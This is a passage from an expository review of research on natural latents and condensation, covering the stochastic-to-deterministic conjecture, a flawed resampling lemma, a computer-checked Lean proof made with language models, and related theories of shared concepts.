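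Alfred Harwood replied with an example to check that he had understood the problem. He imagined 32 coins labelled with five-digit binary numbers, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. Noise in the flips mostly hides the label's last digits, so he suggested keeping only the first digit. One of the pair answered that Harwood had the general idea right, but that the first digit alone would not mediate between the batches. A proof along these lines would have to show that it is always possible to keep enough digits for mediation but few enough for either batch to determine them.

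Another reader looked for such a cut-off in a simpler case, two flips of a coin whose bias is either k or 1 − k. At about k = 0.08, the bias and a constant are equally bad latents. Seeing either flip leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the bias, and using a constant leaves 0.40 bits of shared information between the flips unexplained. The best choice therefore switches abruptly from the bias to a constant as k rises past this value, and the reader could not find a general construction that switched at the right point.

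One of the pair also advised against latents that are functions of the observables, expecting them to make the KL divergences blow up. After a reader questioned this advice, its author agreed it was wrong. Anyone relying on the founders' intuition would have searched in the wrong place.

### The XOR example

The most serious challenge used XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Let X be 1 with probability p = 0.9. Z is a copy of X with probability r = 0.44 and otherwise a new draw with the same odds. Y is a fair coin toss. The observables are A = X ⊕ Y and B = Y ⊕ Z, and the proposed latent is Y.

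All three of Y's stochastic errors are about 0.09 bits. Judged by their largest error, the obvious deterministic choices are more than five times worse, at 0.47 bits for Y itself, 0.47 for a copy of A and 0.53 for a constant. The reader who posted the example first claimed that Y mediates perfectly. One of the pair noticed that it doesn't, and the reader corrected the claim and confirmed the rest with hand-written code.

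The example shows that no proof using only these simple latents can guarantee a largest error of 2ε or 3ε. It also shows that rounding isn't enough, because Y is already a single bit. But it doesn't refute the conjecture, because the same reader found a better latent, which is 1 only if A and B are both 1, and its largest error is about 2.5 times Y's. A computer search then found other distributions where this latent was also more than five times worse than Y.

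A and B are a fair bit and a noisy copy of it with an error rate of about 10%, almost the same pair that has no exact natural latent. The example is less alarming if you add up the three errors. Y's stochastic errors total 0.27 bits. A copy of A mediates perfectly, and A determines it exactly, so its only error is the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about A that remain when you know B, which is about 1.7 times Y's total. So the apparent factor of five comes largely from the choice of measure, and the theorem that Lorell eventually published uses the total.

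### The second bounty

On 6 May 2025 the pair posted a stronger problem and offered another $500 for solving it. A solution would also earn the original $500, since it would settle both problems. The pair asked whether any two observables have a maximal latent among those that satisfy the stochastic redundancy conditions, whether or not they mediate. The maximal latent would contain nearly all the information about the observables that any other such latent contains, and the observables together would nearly determine it.

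One reader recognized this as a generalization of Gács–Körner common information, an established measure of what two variables both determine exactly, and doubted that the problem was tractable. The discussion also produced a sketch of a counterexample. Suppose the permitted error is 0.5 bits, and the observables are 100 independent fair bits and a noisy copy of each, which is wrong 10% of the time. Any single bit qualifies as redundant, because its copy leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A latent that contained all 100 bits would have an error of about 47 bits, and adding more bits would increase the error without limit. The sketch doesn't prove that no other latent could capture the shared information with less error.

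### The proof of August 2025

No outsider won the first prize. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on the problem themselves, and on 22 August 2025 they closed the bounty with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Their proof turned a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one in three steps.

1. Resample the latent. Ignore its actual value and draw a new one, Λ′, from its probabilities given X₂ alone. Once you know X₂, X₁ cannot add anything about Λ′, so one of the redundancy conditions now holds exactly. The pair relied on a separate lemma to show that the other conditions do not get much worse.
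2. Replace Λ′ with a latent that is at least as good on all three conditions and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can reduce one of its errors without increasing another. The pair used calculus to find what such a latent must look like when one redundancy condition holds exactly. Any two of its values either imply the same probabilities for X₂ or never occur with the same value of X₂.
3. Coarse-grain the latent by merging all values that imply the same probabilities for X₂. This makes none of the errors worse, and each value of X₂ now goes with only one value of the latent.

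The resulting latent Λ is a function of X₂, so knowing X₂ removes any uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₁ is known. H(Λ | X₁) therefore equals I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), and a small stochastic error becomes a small deterministic error. The pair had not expected Pareto-optimal latents to fall into neat blocks even when no exact natural latent exists, and called this a "very welcome surprise".

A reader illustrated the theorem with a bathroom. The temperature roughly determines whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples, but you can't work out the temperature from either. One of the pair agreed that this was a good example. The coarse-grained latent would probably just be whether the mirror fogs at that temperature. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give you goose pimples. Most other readers congratulated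 the pair. One had worried that the programme was only strengthening its foundations, and now saw that deeper progress was possible.

### The false lemma

Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty at Dovetail, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before they started. They decided to work through the proof and improve its bound instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure of it. They reported it in mid-October 2025, about seven weeks after the proof appeared.

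The flaw was in the lemma behind the resampling step, which Wentworth and Lorell had published as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed that if Λ satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε, then the resampled Λ′ satisfies the condition that isn't exact to within 9ε:

I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) ≤ 9ε

This is intuitively plausible. If X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about Λ, it shouldn't matter much whether you draw the value from X₂ alone or from both.

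In the attempted proof, Wentworth and Lorell first scaled down all the errors by the same factor by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. A bound that held for tiny errors would then hold for all errors. For tiny errors, they approximated KL divergence by twice the squared Hellinger distance, where Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. Getting from one distribution to the other then took three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2). The total distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring it gives the factor of nine.

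However, the approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, not just a small difference between them. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome a 10% chance and the other gives it 1%. If blanks shrink both a thousandfold, to 0.01% and 0.001%, one is still ten times the other. The true divergence stays at about 1.5 times the approximation however much both shrink. If one probability is a million times the other, the divergence stays at about 6.4 times the approximation. One reader had been suspicious of the scaling step because it "feels like magic", but had not found the mistake.

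Harwood and Gillen also had counterexamples to the lemma, so repairing the proof could not save it. A simpler counterexample than theirs uses two alarms. Half the time both are on, one time in a million only the second is on, and the rest of the time both are off. When the first alarm is on, a fair coin toss sets the latent to 1 for heads or 0 for tails. When the first alarm is off, the latent is 0. If you know the state of the first alarm, the second adds no information about the latent, and if you know the state of the second, the first adds about a millionth of a bit.

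Redrawing the record from the second alarm alone makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only that alarm is on. But someone who sees only that the first alarm is off would give a 1 a probability of one in a million. These rare but very unexpected 1s increase the error to about 9.7 millionths of a bit, more than nine times the original. The factor is nearly 20 if the alarms disagree only once in a trillion times, and it grows without limit as disagreements become rarer. The lemma also assumed that every combination of values is possible, but giving the missing combinations a negligible probability satisfies that assumption and barely changes these numbers.

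Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample exceeded the bound, with a ratio of more than 10. Adding mediation as an assumption helped less than they had hoped. Their experiments had suggested that the resampled error would be at most about equal to the sum of the three original errors, but one example had a ratio of about 3.4. With Lorell's help, they then strengthened the counterexamples until the error of the resampling step was unbounded.

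Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar numerical counterexamples, in which nearly all the probability was on one outcome, and had dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood nearly did the same, and spent a full day looking for a bug in their code. They then switched to software with adjustable precision, but it had a real bug that occasionally caused them trouble, so they moved to another program. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell, they had a reason to persist, because they wanted numerical evidence for a better bound before they tried to prove one.

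### What the error affected

The pair at first thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, and they considered replacing KL divergence as their measure of error. Gillen thought replacing it might be unnecessary. He had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the full conjecture, rather than the lemma, and found none. In his searches, the best deterministic latent was always within a factor of two of the best stochastic one. The later proof keeps KL divergence, which supports his view.

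Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper does not use the lemma in its theorems. It assumes deterministic natural latents, and Ebtekar's separate proof of its first theorem doesn't involve resampling either. But the paper lost generality, since its theorems might have been correct but too narrow for ordinary Bayesian models.

With some help from a language model, the pair did salvage a result from the lemma. If you alter a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other, its divergence from the original is at most the sum of the divergences that each change would cause alone. This is weaker than it sounds, because the divergence weights events by their probability in the original distribution, so rare events add little. In the alarm example, the original record is never 1 while the first alarm is off, so the surprise that causes the problem hardly adds to the divergence.

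On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a proof that resampling works if you measure errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average instead of with each other. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so no outcome can be a million times likelier under one of them than under the average. The square root of this divergence also behaves like a true distance. Lorell showed that after resampling, each error is at most five times the total of the original three. He was not sure that the pair should switch measures, and the result did not prove the original conjecture.

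### Harwood and Gillen's attempt

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. Harwood first showed that some deterministic latent always has a total error of at most the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). A constant latent has only a mediation error, which equals the first quantity. A latent that copies one observable has only the error from predicting that observable with the other.

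To complete the proof this way, they needed to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than this minimum. They assumed that one could and looked for a contradiction, but didn't find one. They also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones, but the standard inequality for mixtures gives an upper bound on the stochastic error, and they needed a lower bound.

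A reader then showed that the minimum could not work in general. In the reader's counterexample, X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits match and whose other bits are independent. The first k bits are a deterministic natural latent with no error, but all three quantities in Harwood's minimum equal k bits. A general proof would need more complicated deterministic latents than constants and copies.

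Their main positive result concerned the smallest interesting case, in which each observable is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. They found a formula for what they believed was the best stochastic latent and compared it with the best deterministic one. The deterministic total was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic total. They called this almost a proof, because they had shown that their stochastic latent was better than its immediate neighbours but not that it was better than every alternative. Searches over observables with three possible values gave a worst ratio of about 1.79, though the optimizer often got stuck.

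When Harwood and Gillen wrote up this work in January 2026, they still thought the conjecture was true but had no good leads on a general proof. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might find one in the next year or two, and a proof came seven months later.

### A computer-checked proof

Lorell posted the new proof on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month experimenting with ways to use large language models in mathematical research, and the models worked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For any two observables with finitely many possible values, the theorem guarantees a function of the observables whose three deterministic errors add up to at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. The constant C is the same for every pair of observables.

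Lorell's value for C was 1,771, compared with a factor of nine in the failed proof of 2025. The result settles the conjecture in principle, since the deterministic error must go to zero whenever the stochastic error does, but the bound is almost useless in practice. For the biased coin, where the exact bias has a total error of about 1 bit, the theorem guarantees a deterministic error of at most 1,771 bits. The two batches share only 3.9 bits, so a constant latent would do better than this guarantee.

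Nobody has explained the main idea of the new proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Lorell had not studied the proof's internals closely and chose not to write it out because it was too ugly. When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he had no idea. An AI analysis of a later version listed among its ingredients maximal correlation, the strongest correlation possible between a function of one variable and a function of the other. This hints at the method but doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

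Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. A model might prove a slightly different statement or add a convenient assumption. Before Lorell's post appeared, one reader had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI. The reader connected Lorell's files to this version with a little extra code and ran the proof through a stricter checker designed to resist tampering. Another reader checked the main statement and its definitions and found them correct. Others had AI models look for loopholes. The human-written version is the best evidence, because someone who accepts it and trusts Lean's core needn't trust any AI output.

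Contributors quickly improved the constant. Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped reduce it to 698, and a later contribution reduced it to 96. Lorell had expected the true value to be near 1.84, close to Harwood and Gillen's estimate, but a reader posted a Lean proof that it is at least 1.948. Lorell's first priority was to reach a constant between 2 and 5. One reader planned to wait for a small constant before studying the proof, and another expected that only a nearly tight bound would reveal much about the problem's structure.

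A reader also extended the theorem to any number of observables, mainly with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though the constant then depends on that number. The first proof covered only the weaker form of redundancy, in which all but one of the observables together must determine the latent. After posting it, the reader noticed that it didn't cover the stronger form they had intended, in which each observable alone determines the latent, and later added proofs of both. This illustrates the risk with Lean that a valid proof may be of the wrong statement.

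### A stronger version that fails

One reader disliked adding the errors together, because a deterministic latent could then mediate much worse than the stochastic one as long as its total error was acceptable. The reader proposed a stronger version in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and only the redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor.

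Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, while admitting that the mathematics was beyond them. In it, X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X with a 10% error rate. The stochastic latent equals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. It reduces the 0.531 bits that X and Y share by 1%, to 0.526, and its redundancy errors total 0.0047 bits. A constant latent leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained, so the stronger version excludes it. Any other deterministic function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times the stochastic total. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent shows X less often.

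The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can reveal something occasionally, while a deterministic function either reveals it or doesn't. It depends on the exact limit on mediation, because if the rule allowed 0.006 bits more, the constant would qualify and have no redundancy error. The reader who had proposed the stronger version accepted that it was false and started work on a weaker one.

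### How far outsiders got

Harwood and Gillen's discovery is stronger evidence of independent checking than Ebtekar's proof, because it overturned something Wentworth and Lorell believed. It also shows that a newcomer could learn the subject mainly from the public posts. In April, Harwood was asking whether he had understood the problem, and six months later he helped find an error that Wentworth and Lorell had missed. He already worked on related questions, such as when a controller must contain a model of its environment, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for his part of the work on the conjecture. So he depended on Wentworth and Lorell for the problem, but not for his salary or training.

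There was still little checking. The false lemma stood for about seven weeks, even though the pair planned to build most of their later work on it and many readers saw the announcement. Harwood and Gillen might not have read it so closely if they hadn't already been working toward the bounty. The bounty seems to have prepared people to check the founders' answer, though none of them could claim the prize.

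Outsiders had less success at extending the work by hand. Harwood and Gillen made real progress on the smallest case, but they failed to prove the general theorem, and so did every stranger who replied to the bounty. Wentworth and Lorell failed too, so these failures reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the ability of outsiders. Once Lorell had a proof in Lean, readers lowered the constant and extended the result to more observables within weeks. They could build on a proof that neither they nor Lorell fully understood, which would have been very hard with one of Wentworth's informal arguments.

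Lorell's two proofs also provide some evidence of his individual ability, which the joint papers cannot. He wrote both posts in the first person and described the month of work with language models as his own. He could evidently complete a hard technical project without Wentworth doing the proofs, although the question came from their joint work.

The choice of questions still depended mainly on Wentworth and Lorell. Almost everyone in the episode worked on a conjecture that they had stated and offered a bounty for. The stronger version was an exception, and it failed as soon as a model examined it. The reader who extended the theorem to many observables didn't consider it particularly important to the wider study of natural abstractions, and spent a great many AI tokens on it largely because it was a fun challenge. Cheap machine proofs make it much easier to answer a precise question without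 Wentworth, but someone still has to know which questions are worth spending tokens on.

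## Condensation and other theories of shared concepts

Nearly everyone who worked on the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture was answering a question that Wentworth and Lorell had posed, but Sam Eisenstat began with his own question. His 2025 paper, *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, examines when two agents who organize the same data well must end up with corresponding latents, based on the effort of looking things up. Of the theories close to natural latents, condensation has the best claim to having been developed independently.

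### Filing information for later questions

In *Condensation*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks have a shelf of notebooks, each tagged for one or more questions. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook tagged for any of them. Only the amount of text fetched counts, not the shelf space or the clerk's mental effort.

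Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each subject has one self-contained notebook, a visitor who asks about both gets differential equations twice. If the desk compresses everything into a single notebook, a visitor with one small question gets the whole notebook. The best arrangement adds a third notebook, on differential equations, tagged for both subjects. This scoring rule favors putting shared information in separate notebooks, and these shared notebooks are the theory's concepts.

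In the mathematical version, the answers are "given variables" X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents. Each group A of given variables has a latent Λ_A, though most of these can be empty, and A is called the latent's scope. The latents whose scopes include Xᵢ must together be enough to reconstruct Xᵢ. To answer a question about a group B, you read every latent whose scope overlaps B, at a cost that Eisenstat calls the conditioned score:

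score(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents with scopes strictly larger than A and containing it)

The sum covers every A that overlaps B. It uses conditional entropies because any scope that contains A also overlaps B, so you already have the broader notebooks when you open the narrower one. The latents you read are enough to reconstruct the answers, so the score is at least the entropy of the answers, H(X_B). A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every B at once.

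*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen by another fair coin. Each word is cat or dog if the topic is animals, and hammer or saw if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each word's choice within the topic. Kirchner compares storing the words separately with storing the topic once, under either the right scope or a wrong one. The table adds a fourth option, a single compressed record of everything, and lists the number of bits each option requires.

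| Question about | Minimum | Words stored separately | One compressed record | Topic under all three words | Topic under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one word | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Only storing the topic under all three words reaches the minimum every time. If the topic is stored under words 2 and 3 only, the record for word 1 must also include it, so anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 reads it twice. The compressed record has the shortest possible total length, which is the only goal of ordinary data compression, but any question about fewer than all three words requires reading more than necessary.

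### When two filing systems agree

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) exactly separates the two reasons a score can exceed the minimum. The latents may contain information that the answers don't reveal, or they may depend on one another in ways that the broader latents don't explain. Neither is true of a perfect condensation. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) give Eisenstat's conditions for one. Every latent must be a function of each single variable in its scope, and the latents must form a Bayes net whose arrows run from broader scopes to narrower ones. The first condition is redundancy. The second implies mediation, because any two given variables are independent once you know all the latents whose scopes include both.

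Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. Eisenstat proved that, for any group A, everything Bob stores at A or at broader scopes determines everything Alice stores there, and vice versa. What they store at A alone need not match in this way. In the word example, Alice might use a 1 for "dog" or "saw", while Bob uses a 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's. Once they also know the topic, which both store at a broader scope, each can work out the other's bit from their own.

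The exact case follows from the same step as Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem. Everything Alice stores under both X₁ and X₂ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. In Bob's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given what he stores under both. Two independent quantities cannot both determine something unless it is constant, so what Bob stores under both determines what Alice stores there. What Alice stores under X₁, X₂ and X₃ is a function of X₃ and also, by the first step, a function of the material Bob stores under both X₁ and X₂. X₃ and that material are independent given what Bob stores under all three, so the same argument applies, and it can be repeated for larger groups.

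Real data rarely allow a perfect condensation. Information then leaks into neighbouring scopes, so Alice may need several of Bob's latents to recover one of hers. Eisenstat's general theorem, the objectivity theorem, bounds the remaining uncertainty, but the bound is useful only if the latents are fairly tidy. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes "almost perfect condensation" as a sufficient standard. It limits the number of latents, requires any large enough part of a latent's scope to nearly determine that latent, and allows the Bayes net to hold only approximately. If the scopes are also well separated, he expects a one-to-one match between two agents' latents. He can prove theorems of this kind, but he has defined almost perfect condensation in several ways and says there is no good reference for it yet.

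In some of Eisenstat's cases, concepts don't match one-to-one. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each summarize a random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at each tick. Alice records its position at the halfway tick, then at roughly the quarter points, and so on at finer intervals. Bob does the same with slightly different ticks. Both summaries have the right independence structure. None of Bob's records is the same quantity as Alice's halfway position, but he can estimate it from a few of his records near that tick. If human and AI concepts are related in this way, translation is possible, but researchers won't find a single counterpart inside the AI for each human concept.

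### Where natural latents and condensation differ

Gillen and Chiang worked out the formal relation between natural latents and condensation, which they believed nobody had done before. If a natural latent satisfies the strong form of redundancy, in which each observable alone determines it, you can turn it into a condensation by storing it under all the observables and storing each observable under its own scope. The error at most doubles. The theorem that two natural latents must determine each other is then a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

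With only two observables, the theories are almost the same. For example, the fair bit and its copy with a 10% error rate have no exact natural latent. If you store the two separately, answering a question about both takes 0.53 bits more than necessary. If you store the original bit under both, answering a question about the copy alone takes 0.47 bits more than necessary. These excesses equal the errors of a constant latent and a copy of the original bit, respectively, as natural latents.

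The theories give different results when different groups of observables share different information. Suppose two islands each have two weather stations. Every report contains one bit for the season, one for the wind over that island and one for a private reading. An exact natural latent over all four reports can contain only information found in every report, which is the season. But the season doesn't explain why two stations on the same island agree about the wind, so mediation fails and there is no exact natural latent. Condensation handles this case perfectly by storing the season under all four stations and each island's wind under its two. Answering a question about both stations on one island requires reading four bits, which is exactly the entropy of their reports.

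Someone using natural latents could still find the winds by applying the definition to two stations at a time, but would have to choose which observables to group. The conditioned score compares every grouping at once. This is condensation's main advantage, since Chan, Lang and Jenner had complained that Wentworth's mathematics didn't divide shared information into separate concepts.

Gillen and Chiang try a harder case with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters that share one shape, and the clusters fall into two groups. A model that predicts each point from the previous points performs perfectly on questions about the first few points and very badly on most others. A model that generates all the points from one long random vector does well only when the question covers nearly everything. A hierarchy of group centres, cluster centres and the common shape does much better on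 most questions. It isn't perfect, because one point only roughly indicates its cluster's centre.

They also show how to get natural latents out of a condensation. Collecting every latent that contributes to more than one of a chosen set of observables gives a weak natural latent, meaning that all but one of the observables together determine it. For the four stations, this latent would combine the season and both winds. The result is a strong natural latent only if the chosen observables have no finer structure among themselves.

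The reverse construction fails for weak natural latents. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third person records whether the results match. Any two of these three bits determine the third, so the full set is an exact weak natural latent. But every pair is independent, so only a constant can be computed from each of two bits separately, and a perfect condensation would have nothing to store under more than one bit. Storing the bits separately means using three bits to answer a question about all of them, when the minimum is two. Condensation therefore includes strong natural latents as a special case, but some data have a weak natural latent and no perfect condensation. Demski notes more generally that some data have no good condensation, even approximately.

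A biased coin is a problem for both theories. Demski gives the coin's bias as the latent that belongs above all the flips, which is intuitively right. But if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the bias rounded to the nearest tenth has about 3.4 bits of entropy. Answering a question about one flip would then require reading about 4.1 bits, when the flip stored by itself takes one. Using the bias reduces the amount read only for questions about more than a dozen or so flips. Wentworth and Lorell avoid a similar problem with a biased die by treating its 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, and batching the flips works for the coin too. Eisenstat's almost perfect condensation avoids it differently, by allowing latents that can be recovered only from many observations. His example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the total of two rolls from different dice. A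 single total doesn't reveal much about a die, but you can estimate every bias from enough totals.

The two theories also share some weaknesses. Both measure information without regard to how hard it is to decode, so they treat a concept and its scrambled version as equivalent. *Condensation & Relevance* (Demski, 2026) points out that both also start with agents who already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The agents must agree that the readings exist, but they don't have to know what they are. Because neither theory tests the assumption that different minds begin with the same variables, the agreement between the theories doesn't support it.

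### What Eisenstat took from Wentworth

Eisenstat knew about natural latents when he published his paper. According to Gillen and Chiang, he notes in it that his motivation is similar to that of natural latents. He had also written *Factored space models* with Leon Lang, a former student of Wentworth's, and others. In his 2026 post he thanks Kaarel Hänni and James Cook, not Wentworth, for some of the ideas behind his research programme.

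But Eisenstat's aims were different from Wentworth's. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wanted a theory of what agents have in common that didn't assume this. Demski adds that the mathematics came out objective anyway, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to relabelling. This counts in favour of the shared result, because Eisenstat proved a theorem of the same kind despite his different aims and some distaste for Wentworth's conclusion.

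Neither Demski nor Eisenstat explains in their posts how the theory began. Eisenstat may have been thinking about agreement between latents before he read Wentworth, or he may have taken the question from Wentworth and answered it in his own way. The scoring rule and the hierarchy of scopes appear to be Eisenstat's own. So condensation is good evidence that research on shared concepts would continue if Wentworth stopped, but much weaker evidence that it would have started without him.

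Condensation already has contributors of its own. In his 2026 post, Eisenstat wrote that it would be interesting to connect almost perfect condensation with the scoring rule. An Iliad fellow mentored by Chiang did so in *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, proving that low scores guarantee both the recovery of latents and the approximate Bayes net, but that the converse requires a stronger recovery condition. Eisenstat supplied the problem and commented on a draft, but neither he nor Wentworth mentored the fellow. The natural latents programme has few documented examples of this kind.

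Kirchner tried the score on real networks. He took features from small language models, estimated which word positions each feature was about, and calculated how much reading the features would save. He also tested a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding concepts in a network, on artificial data with seven planted concepts. Its features got 86% of the way from the trivial score to the best possible one. Kirchner says he did not test the agreement theorem, which would require training at least two autoencoders separately and checking that their high-scoring concepts match.

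Condensation makes natural abstraction research less dependent on Wentworth, but some of the theory is still known mainly to its founder, Eisenstat. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen describes a version in which the latents are strings that a program reads, scored by their length. This version works for a picture of two red squares, with one string for the idea of a red square and one for each particular square. It fails for a random string of digits in which 70% are ones. Each digit carries only 0.88 bits of information, but no string can be shorter than one bit, so recording the 70% no longer shortens the description. Gillen mentions a repair by Eisenstat, which scores a string by its improbability instead of its length, and thinks it may be unpublished. Eisenstat also invites anyone who makes a serious attempt at his open problems to contact him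 first.

The two groups also overlap a lot. Gillen helped find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's resampling lemma and then wrote the comparison of the two theories. Because the same few people can work on either theory, having two adds less resilience to the field than it would if a separate community worked on each.

### Lines of work that start from the hypothesis

In an earlier sequence, *Hebbian Natural Abstractions* (2022), Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen looked for a biological reason why people would learn similar natural abstractions. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons gets stronger when they are active together. In a simple linear model that limits connection strength, this makes a neuron respond to the direction in which its inputs vary most. People who receive similar inputs should then learn similar features. The sequence addresses convergence, which Wentworth's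 mathematics left mostly open, but both the question and the name come from him.

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on LessWrong, uses the hypothesis as a premise for engineering. If the world has natural abstractions, it might be possible to train a world-model made of them that people could read directly. Ruthenis's work is a possible application of Wentworth's idea, so it adds a contributor to the programme but no separate support for the hypothesis.

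### Levels that predict themselves

Shallow Review's entry on *Natural Abstractions* also lists two works by Fernando Rosas, who studies emergence in complex systems: the talk *Identifying Abstractions* and the paper *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*. The entry groups works by topic, so their inclusion is not evidence that Rosas took anything from Wentworth.

A standard model from physics shows how a symmetry can produce a higher level of description. In the model, 1,000 numbered balls are split between two urns, and at each step one ball, chosen at random, moves to the other urn. The rule is the same for every ball, so swapping their numbers makes no difference. As a result, someone who knows only how many balls are in the first urn can predict how that count will change as well as someone who knows where every ball is.

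The count is an excellent summary by this standard but a poor one by the standard of the Telephone Theorem. Any excess over 500 halves, on average, about every 347 steps. Because the count changes by exactly one at each step, the only information about its starting value that survives indefinitely is whether it was odd or even, which almost nobody watching the urns would consider the important fact about them. Two theories of abstraction, one based on self-contained levels and the other on information at a distance, can therefore give different summaries of the same system.

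### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study causality have another test for a good high-level description. In a causal abstraction, changing the detailed system and then summarizing it should give the same result as summarizing it first and then making the corresponding change in the high-level model. Summarizing first doesn't work if the high-level change is ambiguous. For example, total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds that affect the heart differently, so "raise total cholesterol" has no definite effect until someone specifies which kind to raise.

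The conditions for a natural latent depend only on the joint probabilities of the observables and the latent, not on interventions, so a latent can satisfy them even if no one could change it independently. This matters to anyone who wants to edit a concept inside a network as well as read it. Causal abstraction has its own purposes and would continue if Wentworth's programme ended. But it would not replace the programme, because testing whether a given high-level model is faithful does not show which high-level model different minds will choose.

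### Identifiability

Outside Wentworth's community, research on identifiability comes closest to his question. A model's latents are identifiable if enough data would determine them, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. Suppose Alice explains her data with two independent quantities, z₁ and z₂, both standard normal. Bob explains the same data with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. The two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

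Wentworth and Lorell would count Alice's pair and Bob's pair as the same latent, because each pair determines the other. Researchers on identifiability usually also want to recover z₁ by itself, which requires further assumptions about how the latents produce the data.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) sets out conditions under which data unambiguously determine concepts that people can interpret. It draws on experimental evidence that large models often encode such concepts linearly, as directions in the space of their internal activity. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, start instead from the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They express this through the derivatives of the function that turns concepts into data. In one simple case, every second derivative that mixes two concepts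 is zero, so the concepts' contributions to the data add up, while the parts within a concept can still combine in complicated ways. Bob's mixture of z₁ and z₂ would usually violate such a condition, which gives a reason to prefer Alice's version.

Most guarantees of this kind apply only to a particular class of models, so both agents' models have to belong to that class. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee covers any mediator Bob might use, but it applies only where a natural latent exists, and it doesn't divide that latent into parts.

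Identifiability is therefore the best evidence that the general problem doesn't depend on Wentworth, since statisticians and machine learning researchers have their own reasons to work on it. It is weaker support for his particular answer, because their theorems have different assumptions and conclusions. Condensation supports his answer more strongly, since it matches natural latents so closely that one theorem follows from the other, but it is weaker evidence of independence because its author knew Wentworth's work. A theory that matched natural latents as closely and was developed independently would be much stronger evidence than either.

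## Evidence from trained networks, mostly gathered by others

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two minds must agree, but only experiments can show whether real minds meet those conditions. Wentworth accepted this from the start and developed the theory so that he could run such experiments. He and his collaborators have since run a few small ones, but most of the evidence comes from machine learning researchers who were studying other questions.

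### The programme's own experiments

Wentworth planned to observe which abstractions various networks learned in a simulated system, build a model that explained the results, devise new tests for it, and repeat. He also hoped to prove theorems about which minds learn which abstractions, though he was not yet sure what the theorems should state. The final test was to apply the finished "abstraction thermometer" to the real world and see whether it returned concepts that people recognize. A reader reviewing his project announcement asked what would count as success or failure. Wentworth had not set a threshold, such as how large a summary could be before it counted against abstractability.

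*Computing Natural Abstractions*, a post from April 2021, deals with the simplest case. To calculate an abstraction, you find which values of one part of a system, X, lead to the same probabilities for a distant part, Y. Suppose Y is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise, Y = AX + noise. Two values of X give the same probabilities for Y exactly when they give the same AX, so AX is the summary. Its dimension is the rank of the matrix A, the number of independent directions in A's output. If X lists 3,000 numbers describing one patch of a gear and A has rank 1, only one combination of those numbers matters far away. Wentworth tried to extend the method to more complicated systems, which would have tested abstractability directly, but the attempt failed because of chaos.

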